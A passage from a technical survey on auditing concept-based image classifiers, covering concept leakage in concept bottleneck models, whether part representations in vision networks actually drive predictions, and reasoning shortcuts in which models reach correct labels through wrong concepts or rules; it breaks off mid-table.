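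Another test replaces each concept score with the model's yes-or-no prediction, so that 0.7 becomes 1 and 0.2 becomes 0. This removes the extra information without changing which concepts the model predicts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, applied the test to models that sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. In concept bottleneck models with automatically chosen or labelled concepts, accuracy on the affected robots fell by 5 to 11 points. Supplying the true concept values instead lowered it by 5 to 15 points, so most of that drop came from losing the original scores.

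The researchers found a similar pattern on photographs of 25 bird species. Correcting every concept lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% for a model whose concepts came from an automatic labeller, but raised it from 39.6% to 70.6% for a model with human-annotated concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### Clean scores and bypassed concepts

A leakage score describes a model's concept scores, but the model may not use those scores to predict the label. Skirzyński and colleagues found this in an energy-based concept bottleneck model, which assigns a number to how badly an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together. On the robot task, its concept-task leakage was 0.0017 and its inter-concept leakage was 0.0000, the lowest of four architectures. The standard model scored 0.0523 and 0.0124. These figures come from one training run, but the design explains the low leakage.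 Until someone corrects a concept, the energy-based model predicts the label from the image without using its concept scores.

Further experiments confirmed that the model did not need the concepts. Retraining it without requiring it to learn any concepts raised its label accuracy by about 8 points. Correcting a concept switches the model to its other route, which predicts the label from the concepts. With automatically labelled concepts, correcting at most one concept per robot lowered overall accuracy from 83.8% to 66.2%. An auditor using only the leakage scores would have rated this model the most faithful of the four.

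The opposite error is also possible, because a network can encode leaked information, like any other information, without using it. The standard model had a positive leakage score, but replacing its concept scores with its own verdicts didn't change its accuracy. The researchers had trained its label predictor on true concept values, so it had never learned to use the extra information.

The result also depends on where the auditor measures. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) measured how much the internal representation, rather than the concept scores, reduced uncertainty about image properties that weren't on the concept list. On computer-drawn shapes, an energy-based model removed 47.1% of this uncertainty, compared with 45.5% for an ordinary network with no concepts.

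Concept embedding models have a similar problem. They represent each concept with vectors as well as a score, and predict the label from the vectors. Parisini and colleagues found that with stronger concept training, the scores became cleaner but the vectors carried more information about other concepts.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that not all leakage is a defect. Concept lists are rarely complete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and few people will use it. The paper therefore calls leakage "benign" if the model preserves the label information that the listed concepts lack and keeps each concept's own information in a component that users can change without disturbing the rest. To encourage both, training also penalizes label errors that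 remain after every concept is set to its true value.

The main test used bird photographs and 22 of the 112 available concepts. One model also had 500 extra activations with no assigned meaning. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model designed not to leak. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well. Correcting the first model's concept predictions also made its bird identifications more accurate.

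Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the weights in the two label predictors. For each species, the leaky and non-leaky models shared an average of 4.31 of their five inputs with the largest weights. Two non-leaky models trained from different random seeds shared 4.45. Without the added penalty, the overlap fell to 2.01.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its concepts, and a strong argument for using one when the goal is an accurate model that accepts corrections. It is a weaker defence of the audit. Comparing the top five weights leaves out the other 517 inputs, and many small contributions can add up. The leaky model is right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the other is wrong, most likely because of the 500 unnamed activations.

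Checking for surplus accuracy might not identify this model as leaky either. On a 22-concept version of the same bird collection, Parisini and colleagues found that a predictor given the true concepts reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for the leaky model.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions either. But an auditor wants to know why the model gave its answer, and a non-leaky model's concepts explain that even when the answer is wrong. If there are too few of them, they can't explain why a bird belongs to its species, but that is a separate question.

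Good responses to corrections are also weaker evidence than they appear. In a concept embedding model, a correction selects one of two vectors, both computed from the image. On two of five datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that training with corrections can teach a model to put more label information into the vector that matches the true concept. The correction then improves the answer partly because the selected vector contains that label information. The model with 500 extra activations doesn't have this weakness, because a correction sets a single number to a fixed value. The paper defending leakage accepts that leakage can also make corrections unreliable on data unlike the training data and help a model learn shortcuts.

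The defence's second condition is the most useful part for an auditor. If the extra information sits in a separate component, an auditor can measure how much the answer depends on it and switch it off, which isn't possible when the information is hidden in the score for "has wings".

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to pass on hard concepts, which are yes-or-no values instead of scores. In the wings example, both species would then get a 1 and the label predictor would have to guess. Almudévar and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses on images of objects held by a robot arm. The task was to name the object's shape, which the listed concepts predicted only weakly. A standard concept bottleneck model still reached 99.9% accuracy, almost entirely through leakage, while two models that used hard concepts reached 24.2%.

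The drop in accuracy was much smaller where the concepts were more informative. On birds, accuracy fell from 77.6% to between 73.5% and 75.5%. On animals, one of the two hard models lost about a point, and the other did slightly better than the standard model.

Almudévar and colleagues propose an information bottleneck instead, a training penalty on any information in a representation that its concept doesn't account for. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the representation towards 3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent. Both species have wings, so the penalty would pull their wing scores together. A stronger penalty reduces leakage more but usually also lowers accuracy. In the table below, leakage is the fraction by which the representation reduces uncertainty about relevant properties that aren't on the concept list.

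| Penalty | Robot-arm images: leakage | Robot-arm images: label accuracy | Birds: leakage | Birds: label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Low | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| High | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

A low leakage figure doesn't guarantee that the model relies on its concepts. On another collection of computer-drawn shapes, the low penalty reduced leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, but label accuracy stayed at 100%. Label accuracy fell to 32.2% under the medium penalty and 30.1% under the high one. The measure covers only chosen properties, such as the colour of the floor and walls, so a model can score well on it while its representation still encodes the label in some other way.

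Kalampalikis and colleagues restrict which concepts may influence which labels. In their clothing model, the label "T-shirt" depends only on the score for "tops". With the incomplete concept list, this restriction reduced surplus accuracy from about 31 points to zero and label accuracy from 91% to about 57%, just under the 60% ceiling. Restricting only the links among the concepts left a surplus of 30 points, or 8 when the model also had to treat certain concepts as mutually exclusive.

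The restriction doesn't prevent a model from scoring "tops" 0.9 for T-shirts and 0.7 for shirts, so the zero was observed in an experiment but isn't guaranteed. The restriction also requires a designer who knows which concepts matter for each label, and it doesn't control how the model combines the permitted concepts, so the model could still apply a wrong rule to correct concepts.

To recover the lost accuracy, the researchers added a side channel, a path from the image to the label that carries information not covered by the listed concepts. Accuracy on the clothing task rose to 92.4%. They switched the channel off at random during training, which made the model rely more on its concepts. They also measured the share of its predictive performance that came from the concepts. The side channel fits the second condition for benign leakage, because a user can turn it off and see how well the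 model predicts from the concepts alone.

Most of this lost accuracy comes from missing concepts. When Kalampalikis and colleagues added three concepts about the season in which people wear each garment, the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts alone rose from 60% to 100%. The restricted model then reached 92.3% without a side channel, slightly more than the standard model's 92.0%. Since neither model can exceed 100%, accuracy above the ceiling can no longer show whether leakage remains in either one. To find out, an auditor would have to compare the scores with the true concepts, or replace the scores with the model's own verdicts.

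## Parts and wholes: whether the parts produce the answer

A concept score can be free of leakage and still come from the wrong part of an image. If every black-tailed bird in a collection also has a black head, a network can score "black tail" perfectly from the heads alone. Even when each score comes from the right part, the network may not have used the parts to recognise the bird.

In 1998 the philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that a complex concept is built from constituents and inherits its content from theirs. "Gray car", for example, gets its meaning from "gray" and "car". This relation is stronger than association. Smoke may always bring fire to mind, but "smoke" isn't a constituent of "fire". The principle of compositionality, as quoted in *Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations* (2025), also includes the rule for combining the parts, because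 the same parts can form different wholes.

For a network that recognises objects, constituency raises three separate questions:

- Can a detector find the parts in the network's activations?
- Does the representation of each part concern that part, or does it also describe the rest of the object?
- Does the answer depend on the parts and their arrangement?

Detectors can often find the parts. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes each image with at most 16 part concepts, along with their locations and appearance. It learns the concepts without labels from the activations of DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a classifier given only these descriptions reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for one given DINOv2's own representation.

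### Eighteen invented classes

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned parts of Fodor's theory into tests that a model can pass or fail. They generated images of simple shapes that varied in layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and outline (clean or fuzzy). These eight atomic concepts form 18 combinations (3 × 3 × 2). Each combination was a class with an invented name, such as "dax" for clean ovals in a horizontal layout.

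The researchers tested five image models, three pretrained on large image collections and two trained from scratch. They used a linear classifier to predict the class from each model's final activations, and linear probes to detect the atomic concepts. To ablate a property such as layout, they found the direction in the activations that best separated the property's values and removed that direction.

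| Test | What a model must do to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Predict the right class when one property of an image changes and everything else stays the same | About 98% correct |
| Reuse | Represent "vertical" similarly enough across classes for one probe to work on classes it has not seen | About 75% correct if the probe trained on one class per concept, higher if it trained on several |
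| Modularity | Lose layout when the researchers ablate it, but keep shape and outline | Largely passed |
| Causality | Confuse classes that differ in layout after the ablation, but no others | All five models failed |

The grounding result partly depended on clean training data. In another version, 99% of the images in each class had the same colour. The pretrained models still classified about 75% of images correctly when colour no longer matched the class, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

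Only the causality test bears on constituency. If the layout part produces the answer, a model should confuse a "dax" with the vertical and ring versions of the same shape after the researchers ablate layout. But the predicted class still had the right layout far more often than the one time in three expected by chance. Ablating shape or outline gave the same result. When the researchers removed more directions, accuracy fell for every property, including those they had meant to keep.

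An auditor would have found all the constituents in these models and could have made each one undetectable to the probes with little damage to the others. But the class predictions relied on something the ablation missed.

### Why the ablation may have failed

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the models may store the composite concept separately. Suppose the activations contain one number for "oval", one for "horizontal" and another for "horizontal oval", and the class predictor uses only the last. Setting the first number to zero would stop the probe from detecting "oval" without changing the predicted class. The model could still satisfy Fodor's condition if it computed "horizontal oval" from "horizontal" and "oval" in a layer before the one where the researchers intervened.

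The result also implies that the ablation was incomplete. Every "dax" is oval, so anyone who can read the class from the activations can read the shape too. Since the predicted classes usually had the right shape, information about shape must have survived in a form the probe didn't use. The test therefore shows that the probe and the class predictor used different information about shape. It doesn't show that the class was independent of shape.

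Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that their method removes only linear information, that they report results after removing a single direction, and that their main tests intervene only on the final activations. They note that newer, nonlinear methods could give a different result. Another limit is that all 18 classes are simple conjunctions, in which order doesn't matter. The images include no contrast like the one between a head above a body and a body above a head.

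To see whether the models composed the concepts earlier, the researchers trained probes at every layer. The class became readable only after its constituents did. In most models, the class probe's accuracy was also close to how often the constituent probes would all be right. For example, if three probes are right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 54% of the time. A class predictor that depends on the same information should reach about 54%.

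Agreement on individual images was much weaker. If a probe mistakes an oval for a rectangle, a class predictor using the same information should choose the corresponding rectangle class. In most models, the probe and the class predictor made largely different mistakes until the final layer. Lovering and Pavlick call this inconclusive, because an early layer may not distinguish ovals from rectangles. Both would then be guessing, and their guesses could differ even if they used the same information.

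Later experiments provide stronger evidence about what the representation of a part contains and whether arrangement matters. They use different models and methods, so they don't show which explanation of the failed ablation is correct.

### Leakage between parts of one object

Some image classifiers explain their decisions by parts. For a bird, for example, they locate the beak and present the activations at that location as evidence from the beak. This assumes that those activations mainly describe the beak.

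Vision transformers give reason to doubt that the parts produce the answer. These models divide an image into square patches and represent each patch with a list of numbers. In every layer, attention lets each patch take in information from all the others. By the last layer, the numbers for a patch showing a bird's beak may describe the whole bird.

In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by representing each part in two ways. In late masking, the network processed the whole image before they averaged the activations at the part's location. In early masking, they blocked attention between parts in every layer, so each part's representation depended only on its own patches.

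They then trained linear classifiers to predict attributes from each part's representation. Every attribute belongs to a part, as "smiling" belongs to the mouth. For a part *g*, part specificity is:

PS(*g*) = (average precision on *g*'s attributes using *g*'s own regions) − (average precision on *g*'s attributes using the other regions)

The final score is the mean over all parts. If the mouth region predicts mouth attributes with a precision of 0.80 and the other regions predict them with 0.77, the specificity is 0.03, which means the other regions predict mouth attributes almost as well as the mouth does.

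A low specificity score doesn't prove leakage, because the parts of an object can be correlated in reality. Early masking prevents leakage, so if the wrong part still predicts an attribute with early masking, the correlation must be in the images. For DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2, specificity on photographs of faces was 0.036 with late masking and 0.266 with early masking, so the ordinary representation had lost most of the difference between the parts.

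On birds, the same model scored 0.019 and 0.070. The smaller gap probably reflects real correlations, such as those between the colours of a bird's head and wings. Early masking gave higher specificity on both collections for all seven models that Aniraj and colleagues could test both ways.

Chest X-rays required a different measure because the same disease can appear in different places. The researchers found the region that most strongly predicted each finding and checked whether it overlapped at all with the area radiologists had outlined. For a model trained on chest X-rays, the overlap rate averaged 53% with late masking and 62% with early masking. With early masking, the rate rose from 40% to 90% for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) but fell from 43% to 36% for lung lesions, so leakage explains only some of the misplaced evidence.

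As a remedy, Aniraj and colleagues propose a two-stage model. The first stage uses the whole image to find the parts, and the second encodes each part in isolation. During training, errors in the second stage also adjust the boundaries the first stage draws. On X-rays, the two-stage model had an overlap rate of 76%, compared with 58% for a one-stage model, but it required roughly twice as much computation.

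Isolation alone didn't produce this gain. When the second stage kept the parts separate but sent no corrections through their boundaries, the overlap rate was 56%. With soft boundaries that let through weak signals from other regions, it was 28%. The best version also tended to draw larger parts, which overlap more easily with any outline, so their size may explain some of the improvement.

### Locality in concept bottleneck models

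Concept bottleneck models face the same problem when their concepts describe parts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) say a model respects locality if it predicts each concept only from the region that determines it. Leakage measures for these models don't test this, because they measure how much information a concept's score contains, not where it came from.

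Raman and colleagues test locality in three ways. They search for the change outside a concept's region that most alters the concept's score. They compare the concept's scores across real images where its true value is the same but other concepts may differ. They also mask either the concept's region or the region of an unrelated concept.

On bird photographs, masking the part relevant to a concept changed the concept's score by an average of 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.107 for masking an irrelevant part. In one example, the model's prediction for tail colour stayed the same after the researchers hid the tail, presumably because the model could infer the colour from the head and body.

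In concept embedding models, masking an irrelevant bird part changed the score by 0.034, and masking the relevant part changed it by only 0.035. The comparison matters more than either number, because a small change from masking an irrelevant part suggests good locality only if masking the relevant part changes the score much more.

The researchers also tested images in which each position held either a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so a network gained nothing by looking at the wrong position. Every network they compared predicted the concepts perfectly, yet worst-case changes outside a concept's region moved the concept's score by an average of at least 0.4, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Deeper networks were more sensitive to these changes even when the researchers held the number of parameters constant.

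A seven-layer model did much better on such images under ordinary masking. Hiding the relevant shape changed the score by 0.500, while hiding an irrelevant one changed it by 0.052. The worst-case test shows that someone could manipulate a concept from outside its region, which matters for security. It is less informative about how the network reaches its answers on normal images, so the bird result is stronger evidence against part-based explanations.

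Training on more combinations of concepts reduced how much scores varied between images with the same true value. This fits the explanation that models rely on the wrong part when the training data rarely separate it from the right one.

### Encoding each part alone

A model might carry information about the whole bird in every part without needing it. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested how much part-based classifiers depend on this information by encoding each region without any other patches and measuring the loss of accuracy. They then retrained the last layers under the same restriction to see how much accuracy each design could recover. In a separate test, they replaced a part's pixels with a flat colour and measured how much of the evidence credited to that part remained.

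Some of the results on bird species are below. ProtoPNet and ProtoViT compare regions with typical examples from each class, PDiscoFormer finds parts such as heads and wings, and SOP encodes groups of features separately. IsoPartFormer, the researchers' own model, always encodes parts in isolation. Its "original" accuracy comes from a version with full attention.

| Model | Original accuracy | Parts encoded alone | After retraining | Evidence left after removing a part |
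|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 66.0% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 11.6% |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6% | built in | 91.9% | 5.9% |

The drop in the second column can overstate a model's dependence on leakage, because these networks were never trained on isolated parts. PDiscoFormer regained most of its accuracy after retraining, so its design can work without leakage on birds. The last column is better evidence about the original models. In PDiscoFormer, about two thirds of the evidence credited to a part remained after the part was removed. The part-based models also kept most of the evidence when the researchers repeated this test with blur and noise instead of a flat colour.

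Much of IsoPartFormer's composition rule is also visible. The model divides an object into up to six parts, which form up to 15 pairs. It scores a class by adding one contribution from each part and one from each pair. When the researchers removed parts from images, the effects closely matched the model's reported contributions, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The best of the other models reached 0.34.

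IsoPartFormer's parts produce its answer in a way an auditor can check, but the arrangement of those parts plays little role in the answer. The model centres each part on its own grid before encoding it. According to Tomczyk and colleagues, the pairs also use these centred parts, so the pairs carry little information about where one part lies relative to another.

### Same parts, different arrangement

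In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) raised the question of whether image classifiers need information about how an image's parts are arranged. Their BagNets collect evidence for each class from small patches and average it, so the order of the patches has no effect. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the right class was among the model's top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. Under this averaging rule, a picture of five loose wheels provides more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

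BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet without using how the parts of an image are arranged, but not that other networks ignore it. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled the overall shapes in images but kept the local texture statistics, the accuracy of VGG-16, a standard network of the time, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Deeper networks showed more interaction between distant parts of an image, which averaging over patches can't produce.

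Scrambling an image can also damage its parts, because cuts run through them and create artificial edges. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided this by scrambling features inside the network instead. A first network, which processed only small regions at a time, turned each image into a grid of local features. The researchers could then shuffle the grid before a second network classified it.

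They found that convolutional networks can learn to use fairly long-range spatial relations, depending on the images. Adding a second network that could combine distant features helped much more on line drawings, which have no texture, than on photographs of animals. Within ImageNet, the same network relied more on spatial arrangement for some classes than for others, so auditing one class may not reveal the rule it uses for another.

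The most direct test keeps the parts the same and changes only their order. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one order and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a list of the pieces can't determine the answer. A model gets credit only if it identifies both objects. With nine possible categories, guessing succeeds about 1.2% of the time (1 in 81).

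The 86 models tested varied widely in how often they identified both objects in a pair. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels did so for 23.61% of pairs, while SigLIP, a vision transformer of the same size trained to match images with text, did so for 77.78%. Their ordinary ImageNet accuracies were almost the same, at 76.35% and 74.96%, so you can tell very little from ImageNet accuracy about whether a model uses arrangement.

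A model might identify the object from the edges where pieces meet, without using its overall shape. BagNets can detect such edges, but they scored only 1.4% to 5.5%. Controls like BagNets are necessary because scrambling can add cues as well as remove them. *Beyond Classification* (2026) found that some methods of scrambling images left jigsaw puzzles highly solvable, and warns that the scrambling itself may introduce shortcuts.

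Doshi and colleagues then intervened on DINOv2, which had identified both objects in 61.11% of pairs. Its score dropped sharply when they limited attention in a middle layer to patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they allowed attention only to more distant patches. The supervised transformer, which had scored lower, depended less on distant patches.

They also compared the internal representations of pairs of images. In the early layers of a high-scoring model, two images made of the same pieces had similar representations even if they showed different animals. By the last layers, two images of the same animal had more similar representations, and sharing pieces made no difference. A low-scoring convolutional network never made this transition.

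This is good evidence that some networks combine local information according to its arrangement, but not that they combine parts a person would name. A square piece may contain half an ear and some background, and Doshi and colleagues say their test doesn't directly measure composition from parts. Networks trained on faces provide a closer case. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* found that two of them detected changes both in facial features and in their layout.

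Descriptions of how parts relate are weaker evidence unless someone also changes the relation. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) looked for small sets of image regions that were enough to preserve a classifier's score. They summarised these regions as lists of parts, such as "head and body", or as relations, such as "head above body". The relational rules covered more images than the lists on birds and cars, but not on ImageNet.

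A rule can fit many images even if the model doesn't use it. Most photographs of a perched bird show its head above its body, so "head above body" would describe the regions well even if the classifier ignored their positions. Testing whether the classifier uses the rule would require pictures with the parts in other positions. *Stranger Things* (2026) identifies the same gap for pairs of objects in a scene. It finds that their usual arrangement has no measurable effect beyond that of their often appearing together, but leaves a direct comparison of usual and unusual arrangements to future work.

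### When context is legitimate evidence

There is a strong case against treating information about the rest of the object as contamination, as the experiments on leakage do. A dark spot could be an eye, a nostril or a mark on the feathers, and a network may need the rest of the head to tell which. In *PARTONOMY*, Blume, Kim and colleagues (2025) build a benchmark around the idea that an object and its parts each provide evidence for the other's identity. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that philosophers also dispute whether concepts should be separable at all.

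DINOv2 shows how closely leakage and composition can be connected. In Aniraj and colleagues' test on faces, its part specificity was only 0.018 with late masking, so each part's representation described much of the face. Yet a model of the same type and size did well on the visual anagrams, and it needed attention between distant patches to do so. Doshi and colleagues suggest that its middle layers reinterpret each patch based on the others. If so, the same exchange of information makes a part's representation less specific and lets the network take arrangement into account.

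A model may not store an object's position with the object either. In experiments on models that process images and text, *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that information about the order of objects was spread across background patches.

Raman and colleagues argue that a model may predict concepts accurately from correlated features, but that its explanations then reflect the correlations rather than the concepts. The model also becomes less robust when those features change. Blume and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which models sometimes list an object's parts from what they learned in text, such as that fish have fins, without finding those parts in the picture.

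Both sides are partly right, because context can either help a network interpret what is visible in a part or replace the part. Using the head to recognise a dark spot as an eye is compatible with constituency. But if the network infers the colour of a hidden tail from the head, its answer may be right even though the tail contributed nothing to it.

An auditor can test whether a model relies on a part itself or on its context by pairing the part with a context that doesn't match it. The concept bottleneck model that predicted a wing from the beak that had appeared with it in training failed this kind of test. Tomczyk and colleagues ran another version on IsoPartFormer, replacing a part with the same part from an image of another class. On their fine-grained collections, the replaced part indicated the new class in 57% to 80% of cases and the original class in at most 0.5%. The contributions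 of the other parts hardly changed.

Their model also shows that an explanation can include context. When information depends on two parts, the model attributes it to the pair and lists it separately. Before the final training step, adding pairs raised accuracy on birds by 0.8 points overall and by 2.9 points on the quarter of images whose parts were most ambiguous. Full attention was still more accurate than the finished model, by 0.7 points on birds and 3.1 points on aircraft.

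## Reasoning shortcuts: right answers from the wrong concepts or the wrong rule

An auditor can confirm that a model correctly locates every part of a bird without learning what rule it uses to identify the species from those parts. Some models are designed to show part of their rule, but most learn it from the same examples as their concepts. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, correct answers in training are enough to determine both the concepts and the rule. They also report experiments in which models answered almost perfectly with neither the right concepts nor the right rule.

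### Two functions and one training signal

Their formalism uses two functions to describe a concept-based model. In this example, the model predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd.

1. Every input has true concepts *g*. For an image of a 3 beside a 4, *g* = (3, 4).
2. The function α maps the true concepts to the concepts the model predicts. If the model reads the digits correctly, α(3, 4) = (3, 4).
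3. The function β maps the predicted concepts to a label. The correct rule, written β\*, gives β\*(3, 4) = "odd".
4. The model's answer is β(α(*g*)). Training pushes this answer towards β\*(*g*) for every *g* that occurs in the training data.

Without labels for the concepts, training constrains only the output that the learned concepts (α) and the rule that combines them (β) produce together. An error in α can cancel an error in β, and training doesn't penalize either error on combinations missing from the data.

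A model has the intended semantics if its concepts match the true ones, apart from their order and the names of their values, and its rule undoes those changes before applying the true rule β\*. For example, a model that outputs "7" for every 3 and "3" for every 7 has the intended semantics if its rule swaps the two back. Any model with the intended semantics gives the right answer for every combination of concepts, seen or unseen.

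A joint reasoning shortcut is a concept mapping α and an inference rule β that together fit the training data perfectly but lack the intended semantics. Earlier research on reasoning shortcuts studied neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network predicts concepts and a logical rule computes the answer from them. A programmer usually wrote the rule, so only α could be wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues extend the idea to models that also learn β.

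### Three failures with the same training score

Suppose a model must say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and its training set contains (even, even), (odd, odd) and (odd, even) pairs but no (even, odd) pairs. The model reduces each digit to its parity, 1 for odd and 0 for even. It then subtracts the second parity from the first and answers "odd" only if the result is 1. This rule gets every training pair right. For (3, 4) it computes 1 − 0 = 1 and correctly answers "odd", while two even digits or two odd digits give 0. But for (4, 3) it computes 0 − 1 = −1 and doesn't answer "odd", although the sum is 7. It makes the same mistake on every (even, odd) pair.

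Both the concepts and the rule are wrong in this model, but a model can also get just one of them wrong.

| Learned concepts | Rule for answering "odd" | Answer for (3, 4) | Answer for (4, 3) | Would a perfect audit of the digits notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | The sum is odd | odd | odd | nothing is wrong |
| Parities only | The sum is odd | odd | odd | yes |
| Digits | The first is odd and the second is even | odd | not odd (wrong) | no |
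| Parities only | The first minus the second is 1 | odd | not odd (wrong) | yes |

The model that adds parities answers every pair correctly, including pairs missing from training. Its defect appears only when someone reuses its concepts for another task, such as adding digits. It would then give the sum of 3 and 4 as 1.

The model that reads the digits correctly but applies the wrong rule matters most for the audit argument. An auditor could check its digit readings on all 100 possible pairs and find no error. As with the zebra network that follows "B alone", all three premises hold but the conclusion is false. More careful concept detection can't reveal the wrong rule, because the concepts are already perfect. With 25 pairs missing, 2²⁵ rules (about 34 million) fit the other pairs.

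### Pedestrians read as red lights

Wrong concepts can also do harm when the rule is correct. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin et al., 2026) describes a self-driving car with a built-in rule to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Because either concept triggers a stop, the network can turn on "red light" for both and never use "pedestrian", and the car will still stop whenever it should.

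Engineers then add an exception: in an emergency, the car may proceed through a red light if there are no pedestrians on the street. When people are crossing during an emergency, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrians", so the car follows the rule correctly and drives into them. The car's explanations were already wrong before the accident, because it would have attributed a stop for pedestrians to a red light. Even a formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would not protect them, because the proof would apply to the network's "pedestrian" concept and not to the people in front of the car.

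This case supports auditing concepts, since testing the "pedestrian" concept on street scenes would immediately reveal the fault. Testing the digit model's concepts in the same way would not reveal its wrong rule.

### Counting the shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues give a formula for the number of joint shortcuts in a task. It rests on two assumptions, that the input determines the true concepts and that the true concepts determine the label. It counts deterministic pairs, in which α and β each give one definite output:

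number of shortcuts = (pairs for which β(α(*g*)) = β\*(*g*) for every *g* in training) − (pairs with the intended semantics)

The zebra task, with no horses in training, is small enough to count the possible models by hand. If the model reads "striped" and "horse-shaped" separately, it can read each yes-or-no concept in four ways: correctly, reversed, always "yes" or always "no". There are 16 possible rules for combining the two concepts, so there are 4 × 4 × 16 = 256 possible models.

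Of these, 24 fit the training photographs. Four have the intended semantics, with each concept either correct or reversed and a rule that compensates for any reversal. The other 20 are joint shortcuts, which all label a horse as a zebra. Four of the shortcuts have the right concepts but the wrong rule, four have the right rule but give "striped" the same value for every animal, and 12 have both faults. A perfect concept audit would reject 16 of the 20 and pass the four with the right concepts. If the training set also included horses, only the four intended models would fit.

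The number of shortcuts grows quickly in larger tasks. For a parity task reduced to a few digits, with no missing pairs, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 63 shortcuts when the correct rule is fixed and about 111,000 when the model also learns the rule. In the largest version they counted, there were about 262,000 and 5 × 10²⁰ shortcuts, respectively.

Most of this difference has no practical effect. A model that outputs only parities never uses its rule's entries for other concept values, but the formula counts every way of filling them in. When the researchers counted rules that differ only in unused entries as one, the numbers of joint shortcuts fell to about 127 and 4.2 million, still 2 and 16 times as many as with a fixed rule.

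### When right answers are enough

The same theory gives conditions under which the audit argument's conclusion is true. If a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the training distribution perfectly and satisfies a condition called extremality has the intended semantics. A model satisfies extremality if dividing its belief between two combinations of concepts that lead to different labels never makes it more confident in a label than it would be if it were certain of one of the combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues show that several popular designs satisfy this condition, though not all concept-based models do.

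Predicting the sum of two digits, instead of the sum's parity, is a task without shortcuts. If a model gave 3 and 4 the same concept value, it would have to give 3 + 5 and 4 + 5 the same answer, and one would be wrong. The model must therefore give all ten digits different concept values, and training on all 100 pairs then determines the rule.

The theory's predictions broadly held in experiments. The table shows F1 scores for a concept bottleneck model trained without concept labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false detections. In the third task, the model sorted computer-drawn scenes into three classes defined by logical formulas, such as "a large cube and a large cylinder".

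| Task | Label score | Concept score | Rule score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Parity of the sum | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Classes of scenes | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

On the sum task, the model learned both the digits and addition from correct answers alone. This is the best evidence for inferring the rule from the outputs, which works without a concept audit when the labels are informative enough and the data complete enough.

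The guarantee holds only for a perfect fit, and real training doesn't always come close enough. The model in the table had a small extra training term that encouraged it to use all its concept values. Without this term, its concept score on the sum task fell to 0.74 and its rule score to 0.37, but its label score stayed at 0.98, so an auditor looking only at the labels couldn't have told the two versions apart.

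On the parity task, none of the designs that learned the rule had a concept score above 0.49. Most of them merged digits, as the researchers expected from simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find the simplest concepts and rules that fit. The low rule scores are harder to interpret because of how they were measured. The researchers matched the model's concept values to the true digits as well as they could, then fed true digits to the learned rule. A rule that has only received two different values may give arbitrary answers for the other eight, even if it works well with the concepts the model produces.

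### Perfect concept labels, wrong rule

A further experiment tests the case that a concept audit would pass. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on the parity task without (even, odd) pairs, then tested it on those pairs. They varied whether the model received digit labels and whether they trained its rule separately on true digits with the correct answer.

| Digit labels | Separate training of the rule | Label score, familiar kinds of pair | Label score, unseen kind of pair |
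|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
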